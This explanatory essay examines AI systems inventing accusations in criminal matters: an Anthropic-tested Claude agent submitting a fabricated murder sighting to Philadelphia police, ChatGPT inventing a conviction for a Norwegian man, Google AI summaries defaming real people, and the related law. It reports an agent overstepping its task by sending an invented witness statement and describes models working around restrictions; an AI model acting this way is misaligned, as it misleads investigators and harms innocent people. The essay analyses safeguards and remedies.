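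That last rule might not have covered the West Ham match. O'Hara told MPs that the report to the safety group was "not evidence" but a mixture of information, intelligence and the commander's views. A lead in a criminal case is not evidence either, so an officer might think the ban still allows them to ask Copilot for one. The duty to check the source does apply, but the officer has to remember it from a short course.

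The inspectorate's full report, published in September 2026, proposes rules that would fill part of this gap. As Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports, the inspectorate recommends that the College update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI, and that chief constables put robust quality checks on intelligence and risk assessments produced with the help of AI. It also recommends that new guidance for safety groups, due by the end of 2026, tell members to declare any use of AI and have a person verify the results.

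A declaration covering the whole report would have warned the Birmingham group that the police had used Copilot, but the group would still not have known which sentences to check. A note beside each claim would have shown which ones.

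## The false murder tip that an AI agent sent to Philadelphia police in 2026

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, filled in and submitted a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene. The model sent the tip by itself, whereas Copilot's invented football match reached the safety group in Birmingham because people put it in a report.

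The model was working as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by opening web pages, clicking and typing. The tip went to spam, so no detective read it. But nobody had asked for a false statement or reviewed it before the agent sent it, so nobody had a chance to stop it, as people might have in the earlier cases.

### A test on random web pages

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, includes the tip among cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves. The form was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the department launched to gather tips about unsolved homicides, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic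 AI*.

Anthropic had given the model the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model had to think of something a visitor might do on a page and then do it. On a library's website, that might mean searching for a book. On a page where police ask the public for information about a murder, the obvious task is to submit a tip, but the model had no information to give.

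ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rules barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The headline of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) implies that the model broke the rule against destructive submissions. That is debatable, because a false witness statement in a murder case can do harm but doesn't delete or damage anything, which is what "destructive" usually means in software.

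The model left the name and contact fields empty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that quotes the company's report at length. It may have done so to obey another rule, the ban on personal data. If so, a rule meant to protect privacy made the false tip anonymous and therefore harder to check.

### What the tip contained

In a three-sentence tip, the agent wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" around a street at about the time of the murder. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

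The police page named the street and presumably gave the time, since the tip gave none of its own. The tip added only the sighting, which the model invented. According to Anthropic, the page did not describe the killer, so there was no description for anyone to match. Outsiders can't confirm this because the police have not disclosed which murder the tip concerned.

The phrase probably came from the usual wording of tips. Police appeals often include a description, and people who respond often write that they saw someone who fitted it. A model that has learned this pattern can easily repeat it even when the page gives no description.

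The Philadelphia tip was vague. It mentioned no height, clothing, car or direction of travel, whereas Grok's biography of Wess Roley described an arrest and a plea deal, and the Reddit post in Providence gave detectives a car to look for. Because the tip contained nothing police could look up, it was less likely to mislead anyone but also harder to disprove. Its clearest flaw was the last sentence, which asked police to contact a person who had left no contact details.

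Anthropic said that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but that further analysis might change this view. The company is judging its own model and has a reason to prefer the milder explanation. The tip's wording does support that explanation, because a writer who wanted to deceive the police would probably have described a person. A detective would have received the same false statement whatever Claude's intent.

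The false tip does not fit well under "persistence", Anthropic's term for Claude working around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, because nothing had blocked the model. Training Claude to stop when it meets an obstacle would therefore not necessarily prevent another false tip. Some news coverage could still lead readers to think persistence explains the tip. The Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), mentions the term, which Anthropic used for most of the behaviours in its report.

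### Eighty-one days

The police date the submission to 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October, but Anthropic says in a note in its report that it shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The dates may refer to different conversations, since Bot Mutiny cites TechCrunch as reporting a notification on the Wednesday and a meeting the next day. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) also describes a meeting between police officials and Anthropic's representatives.

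The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The nine or ten days after it knew are harder to excuse, because Anthropic could have told the police in a short phone call to disregard the tip while the review continued. The delay did no known harm only because the tip was already in spam, and Anthropic may not have known that.

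The police did not notice the tip until Anthropic called. They then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune. Novaknown, a little-known site, reports instead that the tip entered police records and only the email announcing it went to spam. Either way, the false tip stayed on file for 81 days, and someone reviewing the murder could have found it there.

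The department found no sign that anyone had breached its systems. It objected to an AI system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". The form worked as intended, since it lets anyone who can reach the page make a statement to the police.

### How tip lines sort what they receive

Tip lines differ, but typically software removes advertising and obvious junk, then a staff member reads the remaining tips, decides how urgent each one is and sends it to the responsible unit or detective. The detective compares the tip with the case file and, if it seems worth the time, tries to speak to the sender and find a record that supports or contradicts the claim.

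A good tip contains something the sender could know only by having been there. Detectives often withhold a few facts about a murder from the press so that they can recognize such tips. For example, if the police have never said that the victim was carrying a red umbrella, a caller who mentions it is worth interviewing. The Philadelphia tip would have failed this test, since everything in it except the sighting apparently came from the police department's page.

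Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. The filter may have reacted to the empty contact fields, to how quickly the form was completed, or to an internet address that belongs to a data centre rather than a home. Filtering out automated traffic would be a safeguard, at least until agents run on people's own computers. But if the filter rejects tips because the contact fields are empty, it would also discard messages from frightened witnesses, who have good reason to stay anonymous when the killer may live nearby.

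### If a detective had read it

No detective saw the tip, so any account of how one would have responded is conjecture. Most likely, it would have wasted a few minutes of a detective's time. The detective would probably have looked for a phone number, found none, noticed that the message did not describe anyone, and filed it.

The tip could have done more harm if the police had a description that they had not published. The detective might then have wondered how the sender knew that it existed, mistaken a stock phrase for inside knowledge, and gone back to the street to look for a witness who was never there. The victim's relatives might have heard that someone had come forward after years of silence.

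The worst case would involve a suspect who lived near the scene. Suppose the detective thought there was a 20% chance that this man was the killer, or odds of 1 to 4. A real sighting of someone like him near the street might be five times as likely if he was guilty as if he was innocent, which would raise the odds to 5 to 4, or about 56%. But the model had no information about him, so the invented sighting was equally likely whether he was guilty or innocent, and the chance should stay at 20%. A detective who took the sighting for a real one would overestimate the chance of his guilt by about 36 percentage points and would have no witness to question.

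Courts offer some protection against false tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip that a young man in a plaid shirt had a gun did not, by itself, justify stopping and searching him. Philadelphia police would have needed more than the tip to arrest anyone. But a tip can influence a case without appearing in a warrant application, because it can affect whose photograph police put in a line-up or whose phone records they request first.

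The tip could also have helped a guilty person. American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused. If detectives later charged someone who did not match the tip's description, the defence could argue that an unknown witness had seen someone else. Prosecutors would struggle to rebut this because nobody could trace the witness.

### What thousands of such tips would cost

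One false tip is a small burden for a police department, which already gets many from people. An agent differs from a crank mainly in how easily it can send more. Anthropic's test used random web pages, so the agent reached a murder page by chance. But someone could use an agent to send a plausible message about every unsolved case on a police website in one evening. Each message could be worded differently, so a filter that looks for repeated text would miss them.

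The invented figures below illustrate the effect of tip volume. A homicide unit receives 200 tips a month from people, 20 of them useful, and each tip takes half an hour to read and compare with the file. AI agents then add 1,800 tips, none of them useful. In the last row, the unit installs a filter that stops 95% of the automated tips but also 5% of those from people.

| Situation | Tips to read | Useful tips | Share that are useful | Hours of work |
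|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 200 | 20 | 10% | 100 |
| With automated tips | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 1,000 |
| With automated tips and a filter | 280 | 19 | 7% | 140 |

The filter saves most of the review time but loses one useful tip a month, which might be the one that solves a murder. Without the filter, the unit would probably miss more than one useful tip a month, because few units can find 900 extra hours, and staff who read 99 worthless messages for each good one are likely to start skimming. Providence officials had trouble keeping up with tips during a single search, and as far as anyone knows, those tips came from people.

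Circular sourcing may also make automated tips look like corroboration. If ten agents read the same police appeal, all ten may report someone on the street it names. A detective who sorts tips by location would then see a cluster of sightings, even though the department had unwittingly prompted all of them with its own appeal.

### Why false-report law does not fit

A person who sent police the same three sentences as a joke would probably have committed a crime. Section 4906 of Pennsylvania's Crimes Code makes it an offence for people to pretend to give police information about a crime when they know they have none. The section also covers knowingly giving police false information to implicate someone else, but that part would not apply here because the tip named nobody.

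Both offences require knowledge, and it is hard to show who had it in this case. One could argue that Claude, which wrote the false statements, had some kind of knowledge, because models appear to detect that they lack an answer in the research described in the first section. But a court could not convict Claude, because the law punishes only people and organisations. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the staff who set up the test knew about the tip when it was sent. They learned of it in September, long after it was submitted, and the offence consists of giving the information, not of failing to withdraw it.

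The law works better when a person directs the agent. Someone who tells an agent to invent a sighting and send it to the police has the required knowledge and has used the agent as a tool. A user who asks an agent to "help with some cold cases" and leaves it running overnight falls between that person and Anthropic. Such a user may be careless, perhaps very careless, but carelessness does not meet the law's knowledge requirement.

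Lawmakers could close the gap by punishing anyone who recklessly sends the police false information. But honest witnesses are often unsure, and a neighbour who thinks she saw a van but isn't certain which night should be able to call without fearing prosecution. A duty on those who build or run agents would avoid this problem, because it would not apply to people reporting their own memories. It could require them to prevent unapproved submissions to police and emergency services, and to report any that get through.

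After Anthropic briefed the White House, US officials said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. It is unclear how quickly a company must do so, or whether a false tip that breaches no computer system counts as a security incident. Notification also depends on the company noticing the incident, and in this case the police could not have discovered by themselves that a machine wrote the tip. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but argued, in a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, that it showed the need for independent third-party verification.

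### Stopping the form before it is sent

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also moved some tests offline or stopped them, and is changing its training. New tools blocked every case in the report when the company tried them, but it already knew what those cases looked like, so the result doesn't show that the tools would catch forms of the behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

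Turning off internet access is the surest of these measures, because a tip that an agent submits on a saved copy of a police page doesn't reach the police. But the measure covers only Anthropic's own tests. Customers use agents to act on real websites, and other companies' agents can reach the same police form.

A stricter instruction would have been the easiest fix. Anthropic's rules listed what the agent must not do, so someone had to foresee every harmful action. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and using search boxes, would be safer because any action left out by mistake would be forbidden. The company acknowledges that training alone is not enough to make its models behave, at least in the short term, so a program outside the model should enforce the rule as well.

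Browsers usually open a page with a GET request, which asks a server for data, and submit a form with a POST request, which carries whatever the visitor typed. A program between the agent and the internet can let GET requests through and hold POST requests until someone approves them. But some sites use POST for harmless searches and some forms send their contents by GET, so the program also needs to consider where a request is going.

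Human approval works only if there are few enough requests to read. If an agent submitted 1,000 forms a day, a person would need more than five hours to review them even at 20 seconds a form, and would soon be clicking "yes" out of habit. If 1% of the forms went to police, courts or emergency services, an approver could read those ten properly. The screen should show the exact text and the recipient. For a witness statement, the approver should also have to say whether they personally saw what the text describes. Otherwise, an approver might pass the Philadelphia tip because it is polite and grammatical, much as senior officers in Birmingham approved a report that read well.

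Blocking agents from police forms altogether would be simpler than requiring a person to approve each tip, but it would exclude some real witnesses. Someone who is blind or writes little English may reasonably ask an agent to fill in a form about something they saw. With an approval step, they can check the tip, correct any detail the agent has added, and send it.

Developers can also look for mistakes sooner. Searching test logs daily for submissions to police websites would have taken little work and could have reduced the 72 days to one.

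### What the police can check

The police can't rely on every developer to take these steps. They could start by adding a sentence to the form telling automated systems not to submit it. Agents read the pages they visit, so this might stop a well-behaved agent working from incomplete instructions, which is roughly what Claude seems to have been. It would not stop an agent whose user wanted to cause trouble. CAPTCHAs are a less attractive option because capable agents can solve many of them and a nervous witness may give up.

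Calling the sender back is a stronger check, but it requires contact details. Some tip systems instead give anonymous senders a code they can use to return and answer a detective's questions. A witness who cares about the case may well come back. The agent in Philadelphia had presumably moved on to another random page within minutes, so a question about where the sender had been standing would have gone unanswered. A lack of reply is a good reason not to act on a tip alone, though it doesn't prove the tip false, since real witnesses also lose their nerve.

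An agent that stayed available could answer such questions fluently, and AI systems can now hold a telephone conversation too. Detectives would then have to rely on facts they had kept private. A model can invent an umbrella, but unless someone has published that the umbrella was red, it could get the colour right only by chance. Police who put more detail in an appeal may attract more witnesses, but they also give an agent more material to repeat, so they should record which facts they have released and when.

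Police should also keep what their filters reject and have someone read a small sample of it each week. The Philadelphia department could confirm Anthropic's account only because its website had stored the tip. A weekly sample might not have revealed that an AI agent wrote this tip, but it would show whether the filter was also rejecting tips from witnesses.

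## An invented murder conviction, and how models should answer questions about suspects

Two years before the false tip in Philadelphia, which named nobody, ChatGPT invented a crime and attributed it to a real man. In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been in the public eye, asked it "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" to see whether it had any information about him. It answered that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said that a court had convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder a third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

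Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, filed on his behalf. But the chatbot correctly said that his home town is Trondheim and that he has three sons, and it got the gap between their ages roughly right. A close neighbour would have known that the boys were alive, but an employer who checked only the town and the number of children might have taken the matches as confirmation of the rest.

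It is unclear where ChatGPT got the true details. Some may be correct by chance, since about one in eight families with three children has three boys. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb acknowledged that Holmen had made other searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and that these could have influenced the answer. Those searches had produced several different stories, all wrong.

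### The accuracy rule in European data law

noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. Its argument rests on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data law, which also applies in Norway. The article requires anyone who processes personal data to keep it accurate and to take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct errors without delay. noyb argues that ChatGPT's answer was personal data about Holmen, that it was false, and that OpenAI was responsible for it.

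The group asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer and further train the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data, with notice to everyone who had received the answer, and suggested a fine. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's global annual turnover, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

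Holmen had first written to OpenAI and received a template reply. After noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which had since gained online search. noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false information may remain inside the model. When noyb asked OpenAI in 2024 to correct a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could only block the date in answers to certain prompts.

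The birthday case differs from Holmen's because a model may have learned a wrong date from a web page, but probably no page ever called Holmen a murderer. If ChatGPT made up the story as it answered, there may be no stored story to erase. The useful remedy is then to make the model look people up or answer that it has no information about them. Blocking Holmen's name would be cruder, because it would also suppress true answers about anyone who shares it.

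The regulator also has to decide what counts as a reasonable step. noyb argues that OpenAI's standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is not enough, because a company can't publish a falsehood and excuse it with a disclaimer. OpenAI could answer that the law doesn't demand perfection and that adding search was a reasonable step. That argument would defend the current product better than the version Holmen used, which didn't have search.

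noyb wanted the Norwegian authority to decide the case. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly handles sales and that the company had opened it to benefit from the Irish regulator's inaction. By 30 June 2025, however, the Irish regulator had taken the lead. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. Its complaint about the birthday, which it filed in Austria almost a year before Holmen's, is also undecided, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*.

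### Why Mark Walters lost

Walters v. OpenAI, an American case, also concerned an invented crime. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesperson for the foundation, of embezzling its money. Walters sued for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 a court in Georgia decided the case for OpenAI without a trial.

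In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman (2025) sets out the court's three grounds for ruling against Walters. First, a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invents things, had seen several warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters did not show fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and the judge held that knowing a product can make mistakes is not negligence. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

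Goldman, a law professor, says the suit was too weak to reveal much about better ones. He also notes that nobody can win a case of this kind if a warning is enough to defeat a claim. The first ground depended heavily on who read the answer. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) called the answer "obviously erroneous", which was true for a board member who knew Walters but would not have been for a stranger deciding whether to hire him.

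Holmen would face a similar obstacle in a defamation case, because he is the only person known to have read the answer about him. Tedone (2026) explains in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that a claimant in England must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult when few people saw the statement or none of them believed it. English law also hasn't settled who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's answer.

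### Claims that have gone further

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then earned a pardon by working as a prison informant against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports Keene's allegation that in 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving life without parole for the murders of three women. Family and friends saw some of the summaries. Each summary linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claim.

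The software may have confused the informant with the killer. ChatGPT apparently also confused a long-serving court reporter with the criminals he wrote about, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. People whose names appear alongside crimes, such as detectives and witnesses, are at particular risk of this error.

In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let most of Keene's case proceed. Google relied on Walters, but Durkin found the two situations quite different, because Riehl was using a chatbot he distrusted, while somebody who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" expects facts. He also rejected the argument that a link to a correct page makes up for a false summary. Keene has yet to prove his allegations. He says he complained three times in 2025 and received an apology each time, and his amended complaint alleges that the false claims continued until at least late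 September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

Repeated complaints may matter even more for Robert Starbuck, an American activist who alleges that Google's AI tools invented a criminal record for him, including a shooting and a guilty plea. If the court treats him as a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. He had been alerting the company since December 2023. In July 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* under a standard that requires only that success be possible.

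Starbuck's audience figure of 2,843,917 people came from Google's AI itself. Google replied that he can't treat the system as a habitual fabricator and also rely on its count. That objection is fair, and only Google's records are likely to settle the number. His stronger evidence is that two people approached him about the claims, one of whom believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot.

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court granted a publishing house an interim injunction against Google AI Overviews that had falsely linked it to subscription scams, and held Google directly liable (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The judges treated the summary as Google's own content, unlike an ordinary list of links (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Otherwise the publisher would have had no one to sue, because no other website had made the claim.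 Google called the errors narrow and plans to appeal (Canadian Lawyer, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

| Legal route | What it can do for someone falsely accused | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR complaint | Lead to an order to correct or erase the claim and a fine, even if nobody else read it | Holmen has waited 20 months, and his complaint doesn't ask for compensation |
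| US defamation suit | Win money, and let the claimant demand the company's records | The claimant must show that others read the claim and that the company was at fault |
| German injunction | Stop a company from repeating particular claims while the dispute continues | A model may invent a different claim, and Google plans to appeal the Munich order |

All of these remedies come after somebody has read the accusation, so a judgment two years later would not have helped Michael Mallinson, the retired banker in Toronto, on the night his daughter phoned. He might have a better claim than Walters, because Grok answered questions about him in public and other people were already calling him a killer.

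### Written rules for models

Developers can prevent some of this harm by changing how their models answer. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the spec's rules around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

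That last value matters here because the people affected are often not the users. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, committed to protecting "individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". That wording most naturally covers the user, but Steven Grove, the Missouri gun-shop owner, had no interaction with Grok.

A model given broad values must work out what they require when someone asks it to name a murderer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new spec similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples are too easy. A useful hard example would be a question about a man whom police arrested last night on a facial recognition match but have not charged. Newspapers can report his arrest, but he may well be innocent.

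### Faces

The case for a model declining to identify a face is strongest when the photograph shows a private person and comes from a crime scene. A chatbot that gives the most similar person it can name does roughly what face recognition software does, but without the list of other candidates or the supervisor that Detroit now requires. If an image model has invented part of the face, as happened when users asked Grok to remove a mask, even a perfect comparison is useless.

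This rule would still be necessary if a model scored well on a face recognition test, because a correct name can expose a witness or a victim to strangers. The model can't tell from a photograph which of these a person is.

A model that refuses to name someone from their face can still describe a jacket, read a street sign, or explain how to find the earliest copy of the picture. It could also repeat the name in a photographer's caption if it makes clear that the name comes from the caption, not the face. A journalist checking the video of Ahmed al Ahmed would have lost little under this rule, because al Ahmed's cousin provided the name.

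The difficult requests come from people with a good reason to want someone's name. Hospital staff may have an unconscious patient without identification, and a family may think they have seen a missing son in the background of a video. They could go to the police, who can search under rules and be held accountable for the result, but that is slower, and some families distrust the police.

### Private people and accusations

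Holmen's question did not mention a crime. A rule that only screened questions for words such as "murder" would have let it through, so the rule has to apply to what the model is about to write. The model should leave out any claim that a private person committed a crime or is a suspect unless it is working from an official statement or a well-sourced report that supports the claim.

If ChatGPT had followed this rule, Holmen would have read that it had no reliable information about him. The rule would probably also have stopped Grok from inventing an arrest for Wess Roley, who was a suspect but had no such record.

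It would be harder to apply to Shauni Kerkhoff. The Blaze's article named its reporters and cited an expert and a percentage, so a model could have taken it for a well-sourced report. One news organisation's accusation should not be enough when its central evidence is anonymous. If the user already knows about the article, the model can explain who made the accusation and which parts are unconfirmed. A month after the article appeared, the model should have led with the retraction.

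Official sources can also be wrong. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, and a model that relied on the police could have repeated their mistake. A model can reduce the harm by reporting exactly what the authorities did, which here was to arrest him, rather than stating that he stole the watches. It should also give the date of the arrest and look for a later outcome, such as a dropped charge, because repeating an old arrest without the outcome can harm an innocent person for years.

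Private people need this rule most because few web pages exist that could correct a false claim about them. But Starbuck's lawsuit suggests that fame does little to prevent fabrication, so a model should also need a source for accusations against public figures. It can still discuss well-reported allegations about a politician more freely than a shopkeeper's rumoured arrest.

### A source for each claim

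Links help only if the page supports the claim or someone opens them. The pages linked in Keene's summaries did not support the claims, and Durkin thought many ordinary users would never discover this. He reasoned that a citation makes a summary look like a report of checkable facts, so further research seems unnecessary. A false claim with a link may therefore do more harm than the same claim without one.

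A developer can have the system check its answer against sources before the user sees it. The system splits a draft answer into single claims, finds the source passage for each one and compares the two. For Keene, it would have looked for a passage stating that he was serving a life sentence. A passage about Hall's conviction would not support that claim, because Hall is a different person, so the system would delete the claim or look for another source. This takes extra computing time, and the checker can make mistakes, but comparing a claim with one paragraph is usually much easier than generating accurate facts about an unfamiliar person without a source.

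Search stopped the false story about Holmen, presumably because the model found no news reports of such a murder, but in the Bondi case it seems to have led Grok to the hoax site that named Edward Crabtree. Besides checking whether a page supports a claim, a model has to check who runs the page and whether anyone else has independently reported the story.

### Reports and inferences

An answer about a suspect may mix reported facts with the model's own inferences. For example, sources may have reported that the police are looking for a grey van and that a certain man owns one. If the model adds that he may have been the driver, that is an inference, and a reader can miss the change when both are stated in the same confident tone.

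Riehl's conversation shows why a general warning isn't enough. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, ChatGPT told him that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information about the period when it was filed. These were good reasons to stop, but it wrote a summary anyway. The warnings helped OpenAI in court, but they would have done little for Walters if Riehl had copied the paragraph about embezzlement into an email without them.

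A model should put any qualification in the same sentence as the claim it qualifies, as in "He may have been the driver, but the only link is the colour of the van." Someone determined to accuse the man can still delete the second half, but a careless reader is less likely to miss it. If the model hasn't read the lawsuit, it should not write "The lawsuit accuses Walters of embezzlement" at all.

Labeling an inference as speculation offers limited protection when the inference is about guilt, because a post that calls someone "possibly" a murderer still gives strangers a name to search for. When speculating about guilt, the model should keep to places, dates and records that a user can check, and should not name private people. The Philadelphia agent made a more basic mistake when it submitted an invented sighting as a memory.

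### When an answer is worth the risk

A model without a source may still be fairly confident of a fact, and must either answer or abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that would encourage models to choose well. A confidence threshold, *t*, comes before each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. Its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so the expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9.

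At a threshold of 0.9, a model that is right 95% of the time would score an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points, per answer, so it should answer. A model that is right 80% of the time would lose an average of one point per answer, so it should abstain. Under the usual scoring, which has no penalty for errors, both should guess.

This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The invented figures below show what happens at a threshold of 0.9 when the model is poorly calibrated.

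| Model's confidence | How often it is right | What it does | Average score | Average score for the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Answers | 0.5 | 0 |
| 95% | 70% | Answers | −2.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 95% | Abstains | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 80% | Abstains | 0 | −1.0 |

The overconfident model in the second row follows the rule but still does harm, because its inflated confidence puts it over the threshold. The underconfident model in the third row withholds useful answers. A developer can see both problems in the scores and adjust the model, if the test resembles the questions people ask.

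A model can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident about private people. Suppose it is 95% confident on each of 1,000 questions about people and gets 950 right. Its calibration looks perfect, but it may have been right about 891 of 900 celebrities and only 59 of 100 private people. At a threshold of 0.9, it would gain an average of 0.9 points per question about celebrities and lose an average of 3.1 per question about private people. Tests should therefore report results for private people separately. Gemini 4 Argon's low overall hallucination rate may not hold for questions about people like Holmen.

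Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses calibration in a different sense, so despite its title it does not rule this approach out. The paper concerns a model that reproduces the statistics of its training text, and must therefore produce some plausible but false statements. The scoring rule needs a model that can estimate whether a particular answer is true. Such a model may estimate that its guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and therefore withhold it.

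Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the harm from a wrong answer ranges from very little, for a date in a pub quiz, to death threats, for an invented conviction. If a chatbot made 10,000 accusations, each with exactly 90% confidence and perfect calibration, 1,000 would be false. With the threshold and confidence both at 99.9%, 10 would be false, but a developer would need many thousands of test questions to learn whether that confidence could be trusted. For accusations against private people, requiring a source is safer than relying on the model's confidence, however high. The scoring rule suits less dangerous facts, such as when two football clubs last met.

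### What refusal costs

The scoring rule gives an abstention 0 points, so it doesn't count the harm an abstention might do. A refusal to answer might delay a detective with a deadline, or hinder a defence lawyer who asks a chatbot about earlier wrongful arrests by the same police force and is refused on privacy grounds. The lawyer needs the names of suspects, and most of them will be in public court records.

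Refusing to discuss a named person can also leave a rumour uncorrected. A user who asked whether Mallinson had shot Charlie Kirk needed to hear that no official had named him, that he lived in Toronto, and that an account posing as a television station had spread the claim. The rule should stop a model from making unsupported accusations but let it explain why someone else's accusation is unsupported.

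Some refusals could depend on who is asking. OpenAI's new Spec has a section on using context to understand people's intentions, and a company could offer verified newsrooms or police forces wider access to image tools. Anyone can claim to be a detective, so the company would have to check the account. Verified users should also have to keep records, since trained professionals made several of the worst errors in Detroit, Fargo and Birmingham.

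Abstaining for lack of knowledge is different, because no permission can supply a missing fact. If a model doesn't know who broke into the hardware shop, an invented name helps a detective no more than it helps anyone else. The model can still help by suggesting where to look, such as the court's register or the petrol station's camera footage. It should also say whether it found nothing or found something it won't repeat. A reader who confuses the two could take a privacy refusal as a hint of guilt, much as people did when Brown removed pages about Mustapha Kharbouch.

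Refusals reduce the number of people who get a suspect's name, even though some users will certainly turn to a less careful tool, especially if they want a face identified, which search engines such as PimEyes already do. If 1,000 people ask a careful model to name a suspect and 400 go elsewhere after it refuses, the other 600 do not get a name. The effect is probably larger for people who never chose to use a chatbot, because someone who looked up Keene's net worth and found no invented life sentence would have had no reason to search for one.

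The objection is stronger for a company that acts alone, since it may lose customers to a rival whose model always answers. Tests that subtract points for wrong answers would make a model that declines to guess look better in comparisons, which is partly why Kalai and colleagues proposed them. Liability could also help, because if the Munich ruling survives and Keene wins, companies will have to pay for some of the convictions their systems invent.
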